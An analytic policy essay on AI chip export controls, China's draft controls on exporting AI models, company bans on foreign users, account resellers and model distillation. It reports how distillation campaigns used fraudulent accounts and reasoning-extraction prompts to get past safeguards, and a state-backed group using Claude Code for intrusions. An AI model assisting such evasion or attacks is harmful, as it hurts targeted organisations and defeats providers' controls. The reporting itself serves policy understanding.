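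Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling are rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the think tank CNAS that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales and outsiders have to rely on press reports, court cases and market evidence. BIS licensed about six times that median in half a year. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China. That figure measures purchases, so it is a poor guide to how many chips were diverted. Rented chips are even harder to count because they never cross the Chinese border.

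BIS has limited means to check this because the Commerce Department has lost staff and reviews licenses more slowly. The new rule adds applications from five countries and from every data center that already serves large Chinese customers. Reviews averaged 62 days in 2025, so an operator that applies after mid-December cannot count on an answer by the February deadline.

### The industry's objections

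Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, so most of their formal objections are still to come. These may resemble the Semiconductor Industry Association's (2025) comments on the Diffusion Rule, which objected to worldwide licensing of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". BIS has met much of that objection by setting a threshold, exempting recommender systems and adding only five countries.

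BIS usually exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here, so a server built in Taiwan falls under the rule even if the controlled chips are a small part of its value. Operators also have to find out who ultimately owns a customer, which is difficult when the customer is a shell company set up to hide its owner.

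Nvidia has long argued more broadly that controls push Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers such as Huawei and cost American companies revenue that pays for research. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts a tradeoff with competitiveness, but replies that selling H200s gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and helps it develop better models. The institute's argument is stronger in the short run, because Chinese companies would hardly rent thousands of American chips abroad if they could get enough good ones at home. Nvidia may be right over a decade, since customers that have rebuilt their software for Huawei's chips have little reason to switch back.

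## China's controls on exporting its own models

China has begun to limit what its AI developers can send abroad, while the United States is limiting which American chips they can use. On October 16, 2026, a month before BIS issued its rule on rented chips, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48. It contains a draft list of technologies that companies could no longer export freely. It also requires companies to register exports of those technologies, effective the same day.

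Officials had been discussing limits since June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The ministries chose an approach much closer to light registration.

### A draft list and a duty to register

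China controls technology exports through a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Chinese ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Exporting a restricted technology requires a license, and the exporter needs preliminary approval before holding substantive talks with a foreign buyer.

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry propose adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to the commerce ministry spokesperson's answers in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

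The draft has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, but the registration duty will apply until then. A company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, and exports that were already under way on October 16 count too. The ministries list four situations:

1. The company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
2. It licenses technology held in China for use abroad.
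3. The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
4. The commerce ministry notifies the company that it must register.

The fourth resembles BIS's is-informed letters, since it lets the ministry reach a company that the general rules don't cover. Otherwise, companies decide whether their technology is on the list. They report the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and expected price. The announcement contains no criteria for refusing a registration and no penalty for failing to register.

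Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer from a small AI news site, points out that registration is not a license, but some people in China treated it like one. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). MiniMax's shares rose more than 16 percent the next day, as the financial news service 人民财讯 reported in *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Some investors had probably feared that the ministry would refuse or delay the registrations, though the shares may have risen for other reasons.

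### Three tests for a frontier model

The draft would restrict the export of a large model that meets any of three tests, according to Token Runner's reading of its annex:

1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capability is "globally leading", which the annex defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

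The first numerical threshold is the same as in the American Diffusion Rule, and few Chinese models are likely to reach it. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and has 671 billion parameters, far below both thresholds. Kimi K2, which the Beijing company Moonshot published in July 2025, is also far below both. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that also comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

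DeepSeek's newer V4 is closer to the parameter threshold. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, or 80 percent of the 2 trillion threshold. It is very probably below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as well. If DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, V4 would need about 555 billion active parameters to reach that threshold. That is a third of its total, while V3 uses about a twentieth. But V4 has more than twice as many parameters as V3, and a successor would need only 25 percent more than V4 to reach 2 trillion.

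The ranking test is the hardest to predict and may matter most. A lab that trains efficiently can stay below 10²⁶ operations for years, but it would still meet the ranking test if its model were among the world's ten best. Token Runner's account of the definition doesn't specify a leaderboard, and leaderboards rank models differently. Some also list several versions of each American model, which could push a strong Chinese model out of the top ten. Because rankings change, DeepSeek might need a license for V4 on the day it publishes the model but not three months later, after competitors have overtaken it.

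This is roughly the opposite of the Diffusion Rule's note on open models, under which BIS would have raised its threshold as freely available models improved. The Chinese ministries would release a model from control once at least ten others were better, even if all of them were closed. The spokesperson also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

Token Runner could not confirm which companies' models the list would cover, and the ministry named none. The registrations suggest that companies are reading the list broadly. MiniMax's M2, from October 2025, had only 230 billion parameters. Unless its latest models are many times larger, MiniMax registered them because of the ranking test or another item on the list, or to be safe.

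### What companies could not export at all

The draft's strictest AI items depend on a system's training data or purpose, whatever its size. The draft would ban exports of large models that a developer trained on China's "core data" and then offers as a service. Core data, the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, covers information that bears on national security, the foundations of the economy or major public interests. A model trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a license even if it was small, according to ChinaTechNews.

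Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The draft would prohibit exporting high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Other advanced agents would need a license, and the annex gives three thresholds for them: breaking a task into at least 20 steps, running at least 60 agents at once, and using at least 200 tools. If an agent must meet all three, the license requirement covers only large commercial systems, but if one is enough, it covers a lot of ordinary software, because current coding agents routinely take more than 20 steps.

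The ministries would also prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and varies it to avoid detection, but only restrict AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. This distinction is sensible in principle, since defenders need to find flaws but rarely need self-changing malware. But writing proofs of concept for software flaws, the most contested ability in the American dispute over Fable 5, falls between the two categories. The distinction also works better for specialized tools than for a general model, which may be able to do both.

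The remaining restricted items include designs for AI chips at 14 nanometers or below and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster. Both have more to do with building an AI industry than with who may use its products.

### Open weights and API access

Most foreign users of Chinese AI either download open weights or send requests to a model in the developer's cloud. The spokesperson said that the controls don't cover serving a restricted model over an API, but that publishing its weights for the first time is an export. The developer would get an automatic license for that export, in most cases as soon as it files. Anything a developer has already published is exempt.

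| What the developer does with a restricted model | Is it an export under the draft? | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Answers foreigners' requests through an API, app or website | No | Nothing |
| Puts a lightweight version on devices abroad | No | Nothing |
| Keeps offering weights it has already published | No | Nothing |
| Publishes weights for the first time | Yes | An automatic license |
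| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Yes | A license, which may be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Yes | An ordinary license |

The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. By that test, a German programmer who sends prompts to a model in Hangzhou receives only the model's output, so no restricted technology leaves China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on the opposite view in his June letter to Anthropic. The Chinese ministry has given foreign customers a clearer answer than BIS has, but only in a press statement about a draft.

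The spokesperson gave that assurance only for *restricted* models, not prohibited ones. The ban on core-data models refers to offering them "as a service", so a developer that trained a model on core data may not be allowed to let foreigners use it over an API.

The location of the servers also matters. If DeepSeek serves customers in Jakarta from a data center in Malaysia, copying the model's weights to Malaysia is an export. The spokesperson offered easier treatment for a company's own overseas cloud and similar low-risk arrangements. It is less clear how the ministries would treat servers rented from another company, which a Chinese company short of chips is most likely to seek. Such a company might need Chinese permission to export its weights, and would also depend on the data center having US permission for its chips.

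For open-weight models, an automatic license is a much lighter requirement than the one US encryption rules imposed on Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s. But it would still notify the government of each listed release in time to stop it. The ministries could later end automatic approval for the most capable models without building a new licensing system.

The draft also gives developers a mild reason to keep their best models closed, since API access needs no filing. The paperwork hardly matters to a large company that files routinely, but a startup that expects the rules to tighten may take it more seriously.

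### After the comment period

The public could comment until November 15. The ministries had published no amended draft or final catalogue by October 28, according to Token Runner, and the announcement sets no date for one. The ministries put their previous revision out for comment in January 2025 and issued it that July. The revision before that took almost a year. The registration duty could therefore last well into 2027.

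So far the controls have not stopped the release of new open models. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of several models, including some it had yet to release. The ministry cleared both MiniMax and DeepSeek within a week of the announcement. A registration shows only that a company may publish. Whether Chinese labs keep publishing the weights of their strongest models or start publishing only weaker ones will be better evidence of the controls' effect. Either way, foreign users can keep running the copies they already have as an alternative to American models.

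### The 2020 listing and the sale of TikTok

The best-known use of the catalogue concerned the algorithm that picks videos for TikTok's users. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business, and Microsoft and Oracle were among the bidders. On August 28, during the sale talks, the two ministries added technology for "personalized information push services" to the restricted list, without naming any company. The next day a Chinese trade professor, Cui Fan, told Xinhua that ByteDance might need a license and should consider pausing its negotiations.

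ByteDance applied for a license in September. It then made a plan with Oracle under which ByteDance would keep the algorithm, but the plan lapsed in 2021 under President Biden. The listing was one reason it lapsed, and another was that American courts had blocked Trump's orders against TikTok.

China's export control on recommendation algorithms became important again after Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. In April 2025 Trump said that China had backed away from a nearly finished deal because of his new tariffs. The two governments agreed on a framework at trade talks that September, and a Chinese official said it would include a license for the algorithm. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licensed the algorithm to the venture, which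 retrains it on American users' data.

The listing never stopped foreigners from using the algorithm, which chose videos for more than a hundred million Americans. It gave Beijing a say over who could own or copy the technology, and Beijing gave its consent as part of a wider agreement with Washington. The API exclusion in the 2026 draft works the same way, since foreigners may use the model but the state can veto its transfer.

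Officials have also applied the catalogue to an AI company. The founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and agreed to sell the company to Meta. China's planning agency blocked the sale in the spring of 2026 and cited the catalogue as one of its legal grounds, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest. Such a sale fits the third situation in Announcement No. 48, where control of a technology passes to a foreign entity.

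### Security, bargaining or know-how

The ministry says the controls are meant to protect security. Its spokesperson warned that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) repeats the ministry's assurance that the revision is routine and "does not target any specific country, region or entity".

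Security concerns explain the bans on malware generators, core-data models and defense agents well, but not the treatment of general frontier models. A criminal abroad could use a restricted model over an API, which does not count as an export, or download its weights after an automatic license. If the ministries thought these models were dangerous in foreign hands, they would have started by closing those two routes.

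A wish to keep know-how in China fits more of the list than concern about rogue AI does. Chip designs, large clusters and solar manufacturing have little to do with rogue AI, but they all depend on hard-won industrial skills. In July 2025 the same ministries added techniques for making battery materials and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the purpose was to prevent "the outflow of core technologies", and officials quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also spoke of protecting core technologies.

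Publishing open weights need not contradict this, even though it gives away a product that was very expensive to make. The weights do not reveal the training data, the failed experiments or the engineering that keeps 10,000 chips working together, so a lab can publish a model and still have the skills to build the next one. There is less evidence that the ministries want to keep talented people at home. None of the four situations covers an engineer who takes a job abroad, though the third could deter founders from moving a whole company.

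The evidence for the bargaining explanation is mostly timing and precedent. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with Washington, and the talks behind it began in the same month as the American order on Fable 5. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, then suspended them until November 10, 2026, in the same truce that led BIS to suspend its ownership rule. The ministries published Announcement No. 48 less than four weeks before that date. A draft is also useful in negotiations because officials can soften it without repealing anything. The ministry promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched, so it does see access as something to offer friendly governments.

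Still, officials spent months consulting companies about detailed thresholds, which suggests they intended more than a threat. The list's most likely purpose is to keep know-how in China, but Beijing can also use it for bargaining later, as it did with TikTok, even if no one planned that in advance. For now, foreign users of Chinese models have lost almost nothing, but foreign companies face a new obstacle if they want to buy a Chinese AI lab or license its unpublished technology.

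## Company bans on foreign users, and how much gets past them

Anthropic and OpenAI's terms of service forbid people in mainland China from using Claude and ChatGPT, whereas China's draft export controls would let a programmer in Berlin send prompts to a model in Hangzhou. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a list of places where they offer their models, and none of the lists includes mainland China. No US export rule clearly requires these bans for ordinary use. The companies chose them and decide how strictly to enforce them.

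### Country lists and OpenAI's 2024 block

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but at first it did little to stop developers there from using its API. In June 2024 it emailed them that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting July 9. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu quickly offered those developers free usage and help switching. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, kept serving eligible business customers in China. The block therefore mainly affected small developers, while larger companies could still legally buy the same models.

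A company enforces a country list mainly by checking where requests seem to come from. This is inexpensive and stops people who make no effort to hide their location. The Irish public broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2025 that some users in China were still reaching ChatGPT and Claude, and that the absence of OpenAI's products had spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

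### Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on users in unsupported regions to any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. Companies from China had kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. For example, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba could no longer use Claude, even though Singapore is a supported country.

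Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also argued, on commercial grounds, that these companies could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

OpenAI's block came a year before Anthropic's, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's ban added a test of ownership. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible revenue loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent. The net loss was probably smaller,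 because a company short of computing power can sell the freed capacity to someone else. Amodei later cited the lost revenue in the dispute with the Pentagon as evidence of the company's commitment to national security.

Anthropic kept its ownership rule when BIS suspended a similar one in the trade truce with China. The wording that took effect on November 12, 2026, covers any entity controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations in an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A Singapore startup would lose access if a founder living in Shanghai held 60 percent of it. Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification of its existing policy.

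Anthropic can easily enforce an ownership rule against Alibaba, whose subsidiaries are well known. Enforcement is much harder against a small company whose owners hide behind a shell company, because Anthropic has no power to demand company records.

### Identity checks

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The company may ask for a government ID and a selfie if someone has used an account from an unsupported region or resold access without permission.

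The policy depends on where users live and who owns their employer, so a Chinese passport should not by itself exclude a student in London. Users report mixed results. One subscriber said their Chinese passport passed a review, but Anthropic later revoked their access. Another passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second check on November 12. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. People who lose an account are more likely to post about it, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

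Some of the users who reported new identity prompts in November had been paying for Claude for a year or longer. If they were in China, the country list had failed to keep them out for that whole time. As of November 12, Anthropic had not published how many accounts it had checked or closed, so outsiders can't tell how many banned users it catches or how many legitimate customers it wrongly shuts out.

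### New rules for resellers and for training on outputs

OpenAI instead made resellers responsible for their customers. Since November 20, 2026, services that give others direct access to its models have needed its review and approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that using a model only for an app's own features does not trigger this requirement. Approved services must maintain safeguards like OpenAI's, investigate suspected violations and refuse users whom OpenAI has banned elsewhere, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网.

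OpenAI and Anthropic had long forbidden customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In late 2026 both tightened their limits on using outputs to train outside models but stopped short of a general ban, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). These terms are hard to enforce because neither company can see what a customer does with saved answers. Each has to infer the purpose from the requests, and closing an account doesn't remove the answers a customer has already saved. The tighter limits could also burden honest customers who train small models for their own use.

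These rules are all contract terms, so the usual penalty for breaking them is losing the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorized resellers, lists warnings, limits on use, suspension and termination. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mentions loss of access and unspecified "other penalties". Either company could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove who was behind the account and then collect from a defendant that may have no assets in the United States.

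### The charge that scarcity is marketing

Companies also restrict access by holding back their strongest models, and critics suspect that this helps sell them. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed its warnings as fear-based marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, because calling a model too dangerous for the public brings free publicity, and a short list of customers lets a company ration scarce computing power without admitting to a shortage.

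But outsiders have confirmed part of the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. OpenAI was also vetting customers for its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that spring. A company can exaggerate a real danger to help its business, so evidence of marketing does not show that the danger is invented.

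The charge fits bans on countries and owners less well. Barring Alibaba from Claude doesn't make American customers want it more, and Anthropic gave up paying customers. A better version of the charge is that such bans earn Anthropic goodwill in Washington and strengthen its case for export controls on its Chinese competitors. Any goodwill didn't protect the company from the Commerce Department's order in June 2026.

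### Resold accounts

Bans create a market for people who open accounts where they are allowed and resell the access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked this market to crime in November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

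The NCSC based this on incidents reported by organizations in several sectors. It gave no count of resold accounts, and its use of "or" leaves unclear how many attackers used a resold American model rather than a free one they had downloaded. The agency has no AI product to sell. It wants organizations to follow its security advice, but it didn't exaggerate the threat to persuade them. It said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

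虎嗅网 reports that some resellers in the Chinese market charge only 5 to 30 percent of the official price because they draw on pools of cheap accounts. One reseller less than six months old had more than 2 million users and processed up to 18.7 billion tokens in a day. That averages only about 9,000 tokens per user, or a few long conversations, so many of the users were probably inactive. 虎嗅网 does not establish how many users were in China or how much of the traffic went to OpenAI's models. The totals probably come from the reseller, which benefits from looking popular.

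Buyers who get around the bans through resellers pay less than legitimate customers but get lower quality. In audits that 虎嗅网 cites, resold APIs performed up to 47 percent worse than the official ones. About 46 percent of the tests that try to identify a model by its answers failed to confirm the advertised model, so many buyers may be getting a cheaper one. Resellers can also read whatever their customers send, which should be a bigger concern for companies than for criminals with throwaway projects.

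虎嗅网 argues that OpenAI could shut down the resellers but prefers to license them, because they reach customers it can't easily serve itself and can help it spot distillation. This probably overstates OpenAI's power, since resellers replace closed accounts with new ones, but the commercial reasoning is plausible. Licensing also favors large, established services over small ones, because they can afford to investigate their users.

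### What the distillation figures count

Labs that want to copy a model need far more access than an individual buyer does. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run distillation campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
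|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, alternatives to politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1 percent. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns by looking across accounts and finding tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow kind of request.

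Anthropic counted the exchanges in its own records, so the totals are probably accurate for the accounts it identified. Linking those accounts to a particular lab takes more judgment. Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. This is good circumstantial evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

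Anthropic competes with all three labs and used the figures to argue for export controls on chips. But the figures are also embarrassing for the company, because they show large Chinese labs using Claude despite being banned. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Other companies have reported similar attempts. Google said in February 2026 that it had detected, in real time, a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning. The same month, Reuters reported on a memo in which OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and was appealing to lawmakers in the memo. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a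 later campaign that began in the first week of July. The operators sought "protected reasoning", the working notes a model writes before its answer, which OpenAI hides from users. They did not break into OpenAI's systems.

These figures cannot be added together or read as a trend. Google counted prompts in one campaign, while Anthropic counted exchanges across three campaigns. Each company counted only what it detected, so a higher figure could mean more copying or better detection.

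### What distillation copies

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and adjusts its own model's weights to make those answers more probable. The stronger model is called the teacher and the other the student. Training reduces this quantity, summed over all the tokens in the teacher's answers:

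loss = −Σ log P(next token | prompt and answer so far)

P is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the student gives it 0.9. An outsider usually gets only the teacher's text, while a developer that distills its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for all the other tokens, which contain much more information.

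Besides copying a strong model's answers, labs use the model to write thousands of practice tasks. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the scores could guide another model's training.

DeepSeek's own experiments give a good measure of how much distillation can achieve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two ways of improving Qwen, a Chinese open model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices problems and training rewards correct answers. It trained another on samples it had generated and curated using its much larger R1 model.

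| Test | Qwen after its own practice | Qwen after distillation from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on all three tests. Distillation closed about 78 percent of the gap between practice alone and R1 in mathematics, but only 43 percent in science. One likely reason is that science questions depend more on facts, and a distilled model cannot learn a fact that is missing from the answers it trains on.

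Even a small number of examples can improve a model. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. Its score on the same mathematics test rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, before the researchers added a method that makes the model reason for longer. They chose the 1,000 examples carefully from a much larger set, and the Qwen model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. The examples seem mainly to have trained it to apply that mathematics in longer chains of reasoning.

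These results explain why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and account enforcement. According to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran the tests itself, on a product it sells, and attackers will look for techniques the tests did not include. Even if the rate held in practice, a million attempts would yield 2,000 successes, twice the number of examples in the *s1* experiment, so OpenAI would have to detect a campaign before it reached that scale.

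Distillation copies some things poorly. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style, which impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks that those answers did not cover. A distilled model also doesn't automatically acquire the original's safeguards, and Anthropic warns that it may keep a harmful ability but lose the training to refuse. The company doing the copying doesn't learn how the original developer chose its data or ran its experiments, so it may have to copy again when the next model comes out. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model fits that pattern.

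Anthropic also says that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its figures do not establish this. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results, and Anthropic reports no such comparison. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the text on which it trained DeepSeek-V3. Good examples late in training improve a model far more than ordinary web text does, so the exchanges could still have contributed substantially, but their number alone can't show whether they did.

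Anthropic also claims that distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for chip controls. But training on the answers takes little computation. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens. A model with 10 billion active parameters, the size of MiniMax's M2, would need about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations to train on them once. The 760 H200 chips that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a license could do that in about an hour and a half. Anthropic's claim is stronger for reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to generate many answers of its own, and for building a capable student model before distillation.

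### How far open-weight models trail

People who can't use a closed American model may not need to copy it if they can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, found a larger gap in May 2026, putting DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

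The two estimates differ partly because the researchers used different methods. Epoch combined scores from many public benchmarks, which developers can tune a model to do well on. CAISI evaluated one model itself, including with tests that are not public. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American models to be ahead, while Epoch has no obvious stake in the answer. Both estimates predate the strongest models now on sale.

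If these averages applied to hacking, an open model would match April 2026's Mythos Preview between July and December of that year. The gap could now grow. EconoTimes reports that limits on chips may delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, until 2027, and that Moonshot may go 12 months or more between major models instead of about six. These are forecasts, and labs can also be late for reasons other than chips.

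Averages are a poor guide to the particular ability that officials worried about in June. According to Anthropic, anyone could already get that ability by downloading Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that identified the same software flaws Amazon had found with Fable 5.

Breaking into a whole network is much harder. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this on a simulated corporate network, with a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded more often, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. An attacker can try again after failing, and at GPT-5.5's rate, ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But a test of ten attempts is too small to measure the rate well, and a simulated network has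 no defenders who respond after the first failure.

The commentary concludes that the June order did little for security while GPT-5.5 was on sale. That is a fair criticism of an order against one company, but it doesn't show that hackers can do without American models, because GPT-5.5 is also closed and OpenAI can ban its users. To show that a ban on foreign users had become pointless, someone would have to find the same ability in an open-weight model.

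### Denied, delayed or made costlier

How well these restrictions work depends on who is trying to use the model and whether the company sells it to the public or only to approved partners.

| Who | Models on public sale, such as Fable 5 | Withheld models, such as Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users in banned countries | Denied to those who follow the rules | Denied |
| Criminals | Little obstacle, some added risk | Probably delayed |
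| Well-funded states | Slightly costlier | Possibly delayed |

Ordinary users lose the most because they have the least reason to break the rules. A university in Shanghai or a Singapore company with a Chinese parent can't rely on an account that could be closed at any time. Most have good substitutes, so they can still use AI, but of lower quality. Criminals already use false identities and can move to a new account when one is closed. Resale prices suggest that the bans have not made access expensive for them, and the NCSC's findings suggest that cheap open models are enough for many of their purposes.

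A country ban does little to stop a state, as a case reported by Anthropic shows. In November 2025, the company said a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. China was not on the company's list of supported countries during the campaign. Because the group worked on Anthropic's servers, the company could detect the campaign and close the group's accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company could have seen what it was doing.

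A state has more difficulty getting access to a model that only approved organizations can use, since it must infiltrate one of them or wait for a rival model. If the estimates for open models are a guide, this should delay it by some months, which defenders can use to repair software. But the evidence is thin, because a successful intruder would not announce it and the report that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos remains unconfirmed.

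The companies hold most of the data needed to determine how well their bans work. Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but nobody knows whether that was nearly all of them or one in ten. It could publish how many accounts it closes for location or ownership and how many it later restores, without revealing how it detects them. Outsiders could run the British institute's 32-step test on each new open-weight model and record how many months after Mythos Preview an open-weight model first completes it. They could also track prices in the resale market, where access to OpenAI's models should have become more expensive since November 20 if the company's rule on resellers is working.
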